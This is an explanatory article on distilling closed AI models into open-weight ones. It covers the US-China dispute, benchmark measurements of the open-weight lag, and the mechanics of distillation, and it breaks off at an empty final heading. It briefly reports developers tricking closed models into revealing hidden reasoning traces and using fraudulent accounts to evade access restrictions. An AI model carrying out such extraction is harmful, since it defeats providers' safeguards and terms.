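# Distillation from closed frontier models and the catch-up of open-weight AI

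## Closed models, open-weight models and the claim about distillation

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have long used it to make smaller, cheaper versions of large models, but since early 2025 it has also been the subject of a dispute between the United States and China. The most capable language models come from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which let customers use the models but not copy them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are some months behind, and most of the strongest come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. American companies and government agencies argue that these developers keep up largely by distilling the leading closed models. Some researchers who build open models think that distillation helps, but much less than those companies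 and agencies claim. The disagreement matters for policy because the effect of restricting the most capable models depends on what other developers were getting from them.

### Weights, and who holds them

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to text. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and train it further for their own purposes. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) use "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune. They avoid "open-source" because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and some of the code, which others would need to rebuild the model from scratch. Once weights are published, copies spread and the developer cannot recall them. A licence may forbid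 certain uses, but developers can often do little to enforce it.

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, or on those of a cloud company licensed to host it. Individuals use it through an app such as ChatGPT. Companies mostly use an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to the model and receive an answer. They usually pay per token, which is a word or part of one. Customers receive the model's answers but never its weights. Most providers now also hide or summarise the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that recent models write before they answer. The provider can close a customer's account or withdraw the model, whereas nobody can withdraw a copy of an open-weight model that someone else has already downloaded.

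One reason a company might give away a model that was expensive to train is a shortage of computing power. Moonshot AI unveiled its Kimi K3 model on July 17, 2026, and three days later stopped taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. It still planned to publish the weights by July 27. Krywko (2026) explained in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that other organisations could then run K3 on their own hardware, so the model could spread well beyond the users Moonshot could serve. Price is also part of the appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that users in many developing countries see Chinese open models as a good trade-off between cost and performance.

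### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model better predicts each next token. This is the largest stage, and it gives the model most of its general knowledge and command of language. The pretrained model can plausibly continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

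Everything after that is post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gathers prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers, again token by token. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on the open Olmo models, writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that such a collection usually contains around a million prompts. American laboratories pay experts in mathematics, medicine or finance to write the answers, through firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. A stronger model can also write them for much less money, and Lambert says distillation plays its main role here and in mid-training, a late phase of training on more selective data.

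In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores each attempt (for example, by whether a program passes its tests), and training makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. This requires no answers to copy. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues from experience at the AI developer Zyphra that the large gains in ability now come from this stage, and that another model's text is of no use in it because the model has to learn from its own attempts. Another model can still help by scoring those attempts. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), reported that DeepSeek had Anthropic's model Claude grade answers against a rubric, in effect using it as the checker. How much one model can gain from another therefore depends a good deal on how much of its ability comes from each stage of training.

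### Distillation and its three uses

Suppose an online shop wants to sort customer emails into complaints, refund requests and praise. A frontier model does this well but costs too much to run on every message. So the shop uses the model's API to label ten thousand old emails, then trains a small model to reproduce those labels. The small model learns almost none of the large model's other abilities, but it may sort email nearly as well at a fraction of the price.

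The same procedure can teach much broader skills when it uses full written answers or worked solutions instead of labels. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B further. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026).

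"Distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. In soft-label distillation, the method that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution over possible outputs. Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that closed providers do not expose the information this requires. Their customers get only text, so they can only do output-based distillation, which Lambert would rather call training on synthetic data.

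Laboratories often distill their own models. A developer trains one very large model and then uses its output to train smaller ones that it can sell cheaply, a practice that Anthropic calls routine among frontier laboratories. The smaller model is not always weaker. Lambert recalls a period when Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, outperformed the larger Opus, and he credits much of this to good internal distillation from versions of Opus.

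Outsiders may also distil with permission, as with the shop's email sorter. In a more ambitious case, the American developer Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but began supervised fine-tuning with synthetic data from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investor Sequoia Capital, cites this case as evidence that an American laboratory can legally learn from a Chinese model but has no equivalent way to learn from GPT or Claude.

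The American companies object when competitors distill their models in violation of their terms, usually through accounts that hide the customer's identity or location. They and US agencies call this illicit or malicious distillation, and it is also commonly called "adversarial distillation". In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of something similar. Adversarial distillation is technically no different from permitted distillation, since a customer with permission could send the same prompts and get the same training data.

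### What the providers forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic both give customers ownership of the output but limit what they may do with it. In the May 2025 version of its agreement for business and API customers, OpenAI forbids using output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. Two exceptions allow customers to train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they do not distribute or sell them, and to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service. For individual ChatGPT users, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) include a similar ban on competing models and also forbid extracting output automatically.

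Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model without Anthropic's express approval. According to the company's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, customers may, for example, train tools for sentiment analysis, summarising or search, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. The page is not entirely consistent, because its list of prohibited uses includes "using Outputs as training targets for models", which, read literally, would also prohibit training a summariser. Anthropic argues that a model someone else trains on Claude's answers will lack Claude's safety measures, and that a rival that trains one is using Anthropic's investment to compete with it. The company also offers no commercial access in China, so a laboratory there that uses Claude through a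 reseller breaks the rules whether or not it trains a model.

These restrictions are contractual, and distillation itself is not illegal, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne. Lambert recalled in February 2026 that American academics and open-model builders used to worry a great deal about the clauses, that the worry died down during 2024, and that no provider had acted against a smaller developer. The US and Chinese governments disagree about whether a large distillation campaign through false accounts breaks some other law. At meetings in Chengdu in July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators that some of the data collection could amount to intellectual-property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against conduct that was theft, but they made no concrete commitment. In September, after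 a public accusation from Washington, China's Ministry of Commerce called distillation a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the Chinese newspaper Global Times.

### How much the claim asserts

Few people in the dispute deny that distillation is common or that it helps, but they disagree about how much it helps. The claim that Chinese developers owe their progress to distillation has a strong and a weak form.

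The strong form of the claim is that distillation is the main cause of the catch-up. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA (US signals intelligence), CISA (US civilian cybersecurity) and the FBI named six developers and wrote that distillation is the "core—not merely a supplement" of the developers' strategy. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic made a weaker claim, that the rivals' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models".

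The scale of a distillation campaign is a poor guide to its effect, though the agencies infer the campaigns' importance from their scale and sophistication. Lambert mentions many cases in which training a student model on a particular teacher's output made the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict, so a developer could collect billions of tokens and gain little. It could also gain a lot from a small, well-chosen set in a field where it had no data.

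The weak form of the claim is that distillation is one useful input among several. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters this, listing engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other inputs. Beren accepts that text from frontier models is a cheap and efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but thinks it is far from the primary driver of Chinese progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, discusses how developers with less computing power can replicate innovations that others have already made. A fast follower, meaning a developer that reproduces abilities soon after others have shown them, can learn from a rival's published method, or just from knowing that something works, without training on any of the rival's answers.

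The strong and weak forms of the claim differ on how far behind open-weight models would be if their developers had never trained on closed models' output. Under the strong form, they would be much further behind and would stay there, while under the weak form they would be a little further behind, or about where they are now but with more money spent. Proof that a developer broke its contract does not settle this, since the developer may have gained little from the breach. The disputants' policy positions and employers are also relevant. Anthropic cites distillation as a reason to keep export controls on advanced chips, while Beren and Lambert both work for developers that train on synthetic data from other models.

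### Two predictions about restricting the frontier

The question became practical in June 2026, with what Fortune described as a US ban on Fable and Mythos, which were Anthropic's most capable models at the time. People soon voiced two opposite expectations about the followers.

One prediction is that followers will lose access to the models they distill from. Kevin Xu, who writes the blog Interconnected, saw many people confidently predicting that delayed or limited releases of American models would end large-scale Chinese distillation, and Beren repeatedly encountered the view that Chinese progress would then stop or slow substantially. If only a few approved customers can use the best models, followers must learn from older models or from each other's, and the lag should grow. How much it grows depends on which form of the claim about distillation is true. Xu, who leans toward the weak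 form, expects a temporary setback. It would most affect independent laboratories such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have no parent company with large stores of usage data, and would affect those inside ByteDance or Alibaba much less.

The rival prediction is that the followers will gain the frontier's customers. People who lose access to a model will move their work to the best one they can still get. Their spending will move with them, and researchers and computing power may eventually follow. An article in Lawfare makes a version of this argument, claiming that three years of chip controls opened no durable gap and that the attempt to preserve a lead by denial may have sped up its loss. Its evidence includes traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, where the share of Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent in late 2024 to a majority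 in 2026. Yet Chinese models had already overtaken American ones on OpenRouter by mid-June, when the ban was still recent. So although the figures are good evidence that customers will switch, they only weakly support the claim that restrictions cause the switching.

Both predictions could be true. A restriction might slow the followers' technical progress while increasing their sales, and the balance between these effects might shift over some years as they spent the new revenue on data and computing power that distillation had let them do without. The outcome also depends on the kind of restriction. If a developer stops selling its best model but keeps using it internally, the followers can no longer distill from that model, and the frontier keeps advancing. A developer that stops training better models altogether also deprives the followers of better models to distill from, but the level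 they have to reach stays the same.

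## How far open-weight models are behind

Most measurements published in 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best publicly available closed models. The range is wide because researchers use different tests, compare different models and count from different dates. A few of these choices change the estimated lag by a factor of two or more.

### Points and months

Nearly all measurements of the gap start from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring models. One way to turn the scores into a gap is to subtract the best open-weight score from the best closed score on the same day. The other is to take the open-weight model's score and find how much earlier a closed model first reached it.

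In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) reported both the score gap and the time lag for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of hard benchmarks, 9 points below Claude Fable 5's 60. The time lag was only 3.4 months, measured from when OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 51.

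The lag in months is roughly the gap in points divided by the number of points the frontier has been gaining each month. If the frontier gains one point a month and the best open-weight model is 6 points behind, the lag is six months. If the frontier speeds up to three points a month and the gap grows to 9 points, the lag falls to three months. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, made this point about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in *On Kimi K3* in July 2026. He estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier, and more likely six. K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, but he thought each month now contained more progress.

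A customer choosing a model today should look at the gap in points, while someone who has to secure a computer network before today's best hacking abilities become free to download should look at the gap in months.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into a single scale, on which the original GPT-4 from March 2023 scores about 126 and GPT-5 from August 2025 scores 150. Epoch AI calculates it with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together, which makes it possible to compare models evaluated on different benchmarks. The measured lag of open-weight models depends on the index used. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a forum post that recalculated the lag with ECI scores, got a noticeably different curve from an earlier chart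 based on the Artificial Analysis index, in which the lag seemed to shrink sharply at the end.

By Epoch AI's scores, the best American model led the best Chinese one by roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 points in January 2025 and 9 points in November 2025. After Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, the lead was 5 points, with Claude Fable 5 at 163 and K3 at 158. The lead was smallest in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1.

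Epoch AI has also compared open-weight and closed models directly. In October 2025 it found an average lag of three months, or about 7 points. In May 2026 it found that the average lag since January was slightly longer, at four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Narrower tests gave longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, includes a lag of about seven months at reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly (September 2026) and six to seven months on cyber tasks (October 2026).

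The uncertainty on any single ECI score is large compared with these gaps. In the May 2026 data, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3, and GPT-5.5 scored 158.2, with an interval from 155.4 to 165.8. An average over several models is more reliable than a comparison between two. Scores also shift as Epoch AI updates the index. OpenAI's o3-mini scored between 140 and 141 in the October 2025 data and 141.6 in the May 2026 data. Kimi K3's preliminary, unofficial score fell between those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which scored 155.3 and 156.2 in the May data. Its later score of 158 was two or three points higher, which is a large change when the whole gap is 5 points. The increase could come from new results for K3 or from a change in the scale.

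### The lag on hacking tasks

The most detailed public comparison covers only cyber capabilities. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested two Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

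The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The upper figure comes from longer tests in which a model must carry out a whole attack without help. One test, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled, and overall got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

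AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. When a model stalls on one, it is also unclear whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could not keep a long plan going. Still, the longer tests are closer to a real attack, and if open-weight models are weaker on long tasks in general, short tests will underestimate how far behind they are.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, got a matching result for hacking. It judged GLM-5.2 similar in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, which is four months older, but similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of six months. Both institutes compared GLM-5.2 with models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. AISI warned that its result cannot be used to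 predict how soon open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Kimi K3, the next strong candidate, did not do so at once. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes it as well behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the frontier in late 2026

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026 and published the weights on November 4. At launch it looked almost level with the frontier, scoring 55 on the Artificial Analysis index. Only Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 58, while Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no open-weight model had scored so well against the frontier before.

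Four days later Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests in its index with harder ones and raised the share of tests with private questions or answers to 60 percent. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 but K3.1 Pro dropped to 46, so the gap grew from 3 points to 12 although neither model had changed. K3.1 Pro trailed most on a set of difficult academic questions, where it scored 37 percent against 68 for Opus 5.5, and on scientific work in a command-line terminal, where it scored 34 percent against 63 for GPT-6 Astra. In November Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*), 19 points above K3.1 Pro's October score.

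The gap still looks small when measured in months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a second Artificial Analysis scale, the Progress Index, which keeps scores comparable over time. On December 3, 2026, Fable 5.2 scored 368 and K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier.

*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model, first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks, from chip design to finance. The models tested also included new Chinese ones.

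### Why the lag can look too small

A developer can raise its model's scores by training it on tasks that resemble the public benchmarks, or on the published questions themselves. The model then does better on those tests than on other work of the same difficulty. Comparing results on public and private tests can help detect this. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found open-weight models four to six months behind on the nine public tests and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Training for the public tests is the obvious explanation, though the private tests may also cover skills in which open-weight models are weaker. The jump from 3 points to 12 in October is ambiguous in the same way, because Artificial Analysis made its index harder and more private at the same time.

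Benchmarks also become less informative once the leading models answer nearly everything correctly. The leaders' scores can barely rise, so a weaker model that also gets nearly everything right appears to have caught up. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known test of scientific reasoning, in September 2026 for this reason. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* by dividing the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and using different benchmarks for each. They found that a closed developer jumps ahead at the start of an era and other developers then close the gap, and that open-weight models took about half as long to do so in each era as in the one before. However, this is the time open-weight models took to match the first closed model of the era, and the best closed models had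 improved by then.

Effort settings can also make a model look stronger in comparisons. Recent models can spend more or fewer tokens on a problem before answering, and Moonshot ran all its published K3 benchmarks at maximum effort. On the new Artificial Analysis index, Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum, for ten times the cost. That difference is larger than the 12-point gap between Opus 5.5 and K3.1 Pro, which scores 46 and so beats Opus 5.5 at low effort but loses to it at maximum. Effort settings mainly distort comparisons between one model at full effort and another at an everyday setting. The 12-point gap avoids this problem because it uses Opus 5.5's maximum score.

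These comparisons date a closed model from its public release, but Raschka points out that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and in July Mowshowitz judged Kimi K3 to be still solidly behind it, which alone implied a lag of at least three months. Open-weight developers also test models before release, but Mowshowitz thinks DeepSeek released R1 as soon as it could, which made the company look closer to the frontier than it was.

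### Benchmark scores and practical work

Even an honest benchmark score may not predict how well a model does ordinary work, where tasks are longer and instructions less clear. Mowshowitz expected Kimi K3 to do somewhat worse in practice than its scores implied, though he thought they proved it was a strong model. An open-weight model's results can also vary widely between coding tests. K3.1 Pro scored 67 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, higher than any closed model in the October index. But no open-weight model scored above 28 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether the maintainer of a real software project would accept the model's change, while Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent.

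Open-weight models sometimes do well on private tests of realistic work. One such test, AA-Briefcase, gives a model long office projects with thousands of input files and grades the resulting spreadsheets and presentations. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported K3 in second place, with a rating of 1543 against 1574 for Fable 5 and 1347 for Claude Opus 4.8. But K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Opus 4.8.

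Cloutier and colleagues argue that practical use of open-weight models has changed since early 2025. They say nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. This is compatible with a lag of several months, because a model that matches last spring's frontier is good enough for many jobs.

### Why the lag can look too large

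The lag grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release, then drops suddenly. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, although Moonshot may have been improving its models the whole time. The lag would have been only 52 days if measured when Moonshot began selling access. An average over several months, such as Epoch AI's, depends less on the measurement date.

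Closed models are also released at irregular intervals, so a small difference in score can change the measured lag by months. In Epoch AI's data, GLM-5.1, released on April 7, 2026, scored 149.94, just short of the 150 that GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier. Kimi K2.6 came out 13 days later and scored 151.6, above GPT-5 but below Gemini 3 Pro, which had come out only five months before.

The cyber tests may overstate the general lag for two other reasons. AISI did not tune its setup to maximize the open-weight models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before publishing the weights, so a poor hacking result for K3.1 Pro would not prove that it was equally far behind in other fields.

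### Chinese models and open-weight models

Many charts treat "Chinese" and "open-weight" as the same thing. In 2026 this makes little difference when comparing the top models, because the strongest Chinese models have mostly been open-weight. Alibaba also sells models without publishing their weights, but its best Qwen model scored slightly below the open-weight Kimi K2.6 in Epoch AI's May data. In 2023, the first open-weight model to approach the frontier was Llama 2, from the American company Meta, so the 26-point American lead over China that September was not a lead over open-weight models.

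Raschka's figures for the lag on the day the weights came out show how much the country matters:

| Open-weight model | Developer | Weights published | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | December 2026 | 175 |

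By December 2026, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one. R1 was further behind than either Kimi model, although the American lead in ECI points was smaller in the month R1 was released than after K3's release.

The 12-point gap that Artificial Analysis reported in October also depends on counting K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although Moonshot had not yet published the weights. The best models available to download at the time, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32, which was 26 points behind Opus 5.5 and below Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5.

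American labs also vary widely. Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score, which Mowshowitz cited in July, put it about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the Grok models.

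## How a student model learns from a teacher's outputs

Distillation may be able to keep open-weight models within a few months of the frontier, but this depends partly on what a student can learn from a teacher available to the student's developer only through a paid service. Soft-label distillation needs the teacher's probabilities, which closed services withhold, while output-based distillation needs only text. On-policy distillation, which became common in 2026, needs the teacher to score each token of text that the student wrote.

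### Soft-label distillation

A language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small networks to match the probabilities of large ones instead of only the correct answers. They did this because a network's probabilities for wrong answers reveal how it generalises. A network that classifies a photograph of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but many times more than it gives "carrot".

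Such tiny probabilities barely affect training. Hinton and colleagues therefore enlarged them by dividing every logit by a temperature $T$ before applying the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $p_i$ is its probability. A temperature of 1 gives the model's ordinary probabilities, and higher temperatures bring them closer together.

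Suppose a sentence begins "She poured the milk into the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| | cup | bowl | violin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logit | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Teacher's chosen token | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 1 | 95.0% | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Teacher's probabilities, T = 3 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |

An untrained student gives each of the three tokens a probability of one third. Training changes each of the student's logits in proportion to the difference between its probability and the target. If the target is just the chosen token, "bowl" and "violin" are both 33 percentage points too high, so training lowers their logits equally and the student doesn't learn that "bowl" is more likely than "violin". With the teacher's ordinary probabilities as the target, they are 29 and 33 points too high, so training still lowers them almost equally. At a temperature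 of 3, they are 9 and 24 points too high, so training lowers "violin" almost three times as much as "bowl".

The full loss, which training tries to minimise, also includes the correct answer $y$ where the developer knows it:

$$L = \alpha\,T^2\,H\!\left(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\right) + (1-\alpha)\,H\!\left(y, q^{(1)}\right)$$

$p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, and the superscript on each is the temperature. $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$ is the cross-entropy, which for a given teacher is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor $T^2$ compensates for a higher temperature, which weakens the training signal by the same factor. Hinton and colleagues usually got the best results when they gave the correct answers much less weight than the teacher's probabilities.

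They also trained a student on images of handwritten digits with every 3 removed. It still recognised 87 percent of the 3s in the test, and 98.6 percent after they corrected the one number that set its general tendency to answer "3". The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher gave to "3" when looking at other digits.

### Training on text the teacher wrote

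In a language model, soft-label distillation means matching the teacher's probabilities at every position in a text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, wanted a translation model to match the teacher's probabilities for whole sentences, because an early error can spoil the rest of a translation. The ideal loss adds up over every possible output $y$ for an input $x$:

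$$L = -\sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x)$$

Nobody can compute this sum. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about $10^{94}$ possible sequences of 20 words. So Kim and Rush replaced the sum with a single translation $\hat{y}$, which the teacher produced by searching for its most probable output:

$$L \approx -\sum_{t} \log q(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

The student learns to assign a high probability to each token $\hat{y}_t$ of the teacher's text, given the input and the tokens before it. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with the teacher's text as the correct answer, so it doesn't require the teacher's token probabilities.

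Students trained on the teacher's chosen translations did better than students trained on its word-by-word probabilities when translating English into German, and about as well on Thai and English. They did so even though a single translation seems a crude approximation of the teacher's full distribution. In the German-English experiments, the chosen translation had, on average, only 1.3 percent of the teacher's total probability.

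Text alone can in principle convey the probabilities too. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* notes that sampling the teacher's text gives an unbiased estimate of its distribution, so training on samples has the same objective as training on the probabilities. A customer who sent the milk sentence a thousand times would get "cup" about 950 times, "bowl" 47 times and "violin" two or three times. But the customer would have to pay for a thousand replies to estimate three probabilities that the teacher's distribution gives exactly. In a long answer, the same partial text almost never comes up twice, so the student has to generalise from similar passages. Learning from text alone is therefore noisier and more expensive than learning from the probabilities.

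### From prompts to reinforcement learning

A developer distilling from another model today starts by choosing prompts. Lambert says this is often the hardest part, especially when the developer also wants to use the prompts for reinforcement learning. For reinforcement learning, each task needs an environment where a model can attempt it and a checker can score the attempt.

Next the developer picks a teacher and collects its answers, preferably with reasoning traces that show each step, because a bare answer to a mathematics problem gives the student almost nothing to imitate. Teachers' answers have become much longer, according to figures in Lambert's *Lecture 7*, part of an online course on post-training. Stanford's Alpaca dataset (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 200 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3, a reasoning dataset from 2025, had 1.2 million prompts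 and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 per prompt.

Since closed providers stopped returning full traces, developers have either tried to trick the models into outputting them or used open-weight teachers, whose full traces are visible. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) describes an OpenAI experiment in which students trained on exact traces outperformed those trained on summaries.

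According to Lambert, the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model rather than the strongest one. He says the teams behind OpenThoughts and Olmo, two of the leading open projects for training reasoning models, have had great trouble updating their recipes to use the strongest models.

The developer then filters the answers, because the student will imitate mistakes as readily as good work. A program can compare the final answer to a math problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. In rejection sampling, the developer collects several answers to each prompt and keeps only those that pass. But bad reasoning can lead to a correct final answer, and essays or advice have no single correct answer to check against. Students can also pick up a teacher's confident style without its factual accuracy. They learn incidental habits too, which Lambert gives as the reason some Chinese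 models say they are Claude.

Repeated training on model-written text can also make a model's output less varied, an effect called model collapse. Lambert considers it mostly a problem for models that train on their own unfiltered output, and says developers avoid it by removing duplicates, using several teachers and mixing in human text.

After fine-tuning the student on the remaining examples, the developer continues with reinforcement learning. The teacher's examples help at this stage because the student starts out succeeding more often, which gives it more successes to learn from. Suppose the student makes 16 attempts at each task. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, fewer than 2 tasks in 1,000 will produce even one success. If fine-tuning has raised its success rate to one in ten, about 81 percent of tasks will.

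A model can also start without a teacher. Beren points to the original DeepSeek-R1 paper, which describes a reasoning model trained from a pretrained base with reinforcement learning alone, although this was less efficient and the result was slightly odd. Developers can also have the model attempt each task many times and fine-tune it on its own best attempts. Beren thinks the first successes are rarely the bottleneck. Developers struggle more to build varied environments that a model cannot cheat in and checkers that score reliably. Another model's answers solve neither problem. They also save little computing power at this stage because, according to Interconnects, reinforcement learning uses most of its computing power to generate the student's own attempts.

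### The teacher as task-writer, tool user and grader

Besides answering prompts, a teacher can turn a handful of example tasks into thousands of new ones or clean up existing data. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* describes a chain in which a developer uses a GPT model to write training data for a small model that converts PDFs into clean text, runs that small model on a huge number of documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the results. By the broadest definition, the final model is distilled from GPT, but most of what it learns comes from the documents.

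A teacher can also demonstrate how to use tools. When a coding agent fixes a bug, it searches files, edits them, runs tests, reads the errors and tries again. A record of this shows a student when to use each tool and how to recover from a failed step. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists tool-use sequences and error corrections, along with answers and reasoning, among the outputs a distiller can collect into a dataset. Tool use is hard to hide because customers can see the commands that run on their own computers. According to *What I learned this week*, a post on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, a company selling a coding product built on someone else's model also sees the code its users finally accept, perhaps after ten rounds of corrections. A student trained to produce that code at the first attempt could be better than its teacher.

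Grading matters most for tasks without a checkable answer. One example in Lambert's lecture asks for five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. A model first writes a rubric with strict rules (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and looser criteria such as engaging language. The student then writes several answers, and the teacher scores each against the rubric. The teacher acts as a reward model, which means its scores are the training signal for reinforcement learning. The student learns to write what the teacher scores highly, without copying any of the teacher's text. It therefore also learns the teacher's biases, such as the tendency of language models to prefer their own writing.

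Lambert estimates that a human judgement of which answer is better costs from one to more than ten dollars, while one from a model like GPT-4o costs less than a cent. But a million tasks with 16 attempts each need 16 million grades, and Lambert says Chinese developers cannot afford to get that many from one of the best models, such as Fable. The roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek would have covered fewer than 10,000 such tasks, even if all of them had been grades. Lambert thinks DeepSeek more likely used them for a small experiment or to help start an internal model, which could then do the grading at DeepSeek's own expense.

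### On-policy distillation

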